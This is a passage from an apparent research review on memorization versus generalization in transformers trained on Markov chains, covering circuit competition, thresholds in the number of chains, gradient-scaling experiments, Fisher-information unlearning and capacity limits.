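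The networks memorized without first learning the full generalizing solution when there were fewer than about 94 chains, and generalized first when there were more. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to competition between the memorizing and generalizing circuits. The circuit that currently predicts better gains more influence over the output and receives more of the gradient, which slows the learning of the other. Memorizing takes longer as the number of chains grows, while the time to learn the generalizing circuit stays about the same.

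To test this, they slowed the learning of the generalizing circuit by scaling part of its gradient, without changing what the network computes, and the threshold roughly doubled. The intervention doesn't change the loss surface, so each solution keeps the same loss, LLC, parameter norm and program length. A penalty that depends only on the finished solutions therefore can't predict the shift. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula includes learning speed, but it uses one conversion rate for both solutions.

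In a second test, Gibson and colleagues supplied the chain's identity to a later layer, which made memorizing faster and raised the threshold about tenfold. This result is weaker evidence against a complexity penalty, because supplying the identity also makes the memorizing solution simpler.

Separate mechanisms may also mean that the earlier solution partly survives the switch. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) examines transformers that had memorized a short list of regression tasks. The researchers used Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the weights, to remove memorized information. This recovered about half of the performance on new tasks that the network had lost since its best point in training.

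Whether a network ever memorizes depends on a second threshold. Gibson and colleagues found that, above the first threshold, the time from generalizing to memorizing grew roughly as $(7{,}000 - K)^{-2}$, so it would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. They attribute this second threshold to limited capacity, mainly in the part of the network that turns the vector into transition probabilities. In a reduced model of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from that part lowered the threshold tenfold.

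Such a limit need not contradict the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, which uses the loss of an ideal memorizing predictor. A real network that can store only some of the chains has a smaller loss advantage than that predictor. Gibson and colleagues estimate that the share of chains a fully trained network memorizes declines beyond about 256 chains and reaches zero near 5,000. If the achievable loss gap fell linearly to zero near the threshold, the formula with α = 0.5 would give the same inverse-square growth in switch time. Limited capacity would then prevent the switch by removing the loss gap, even if the complexity penalty stayed the same.
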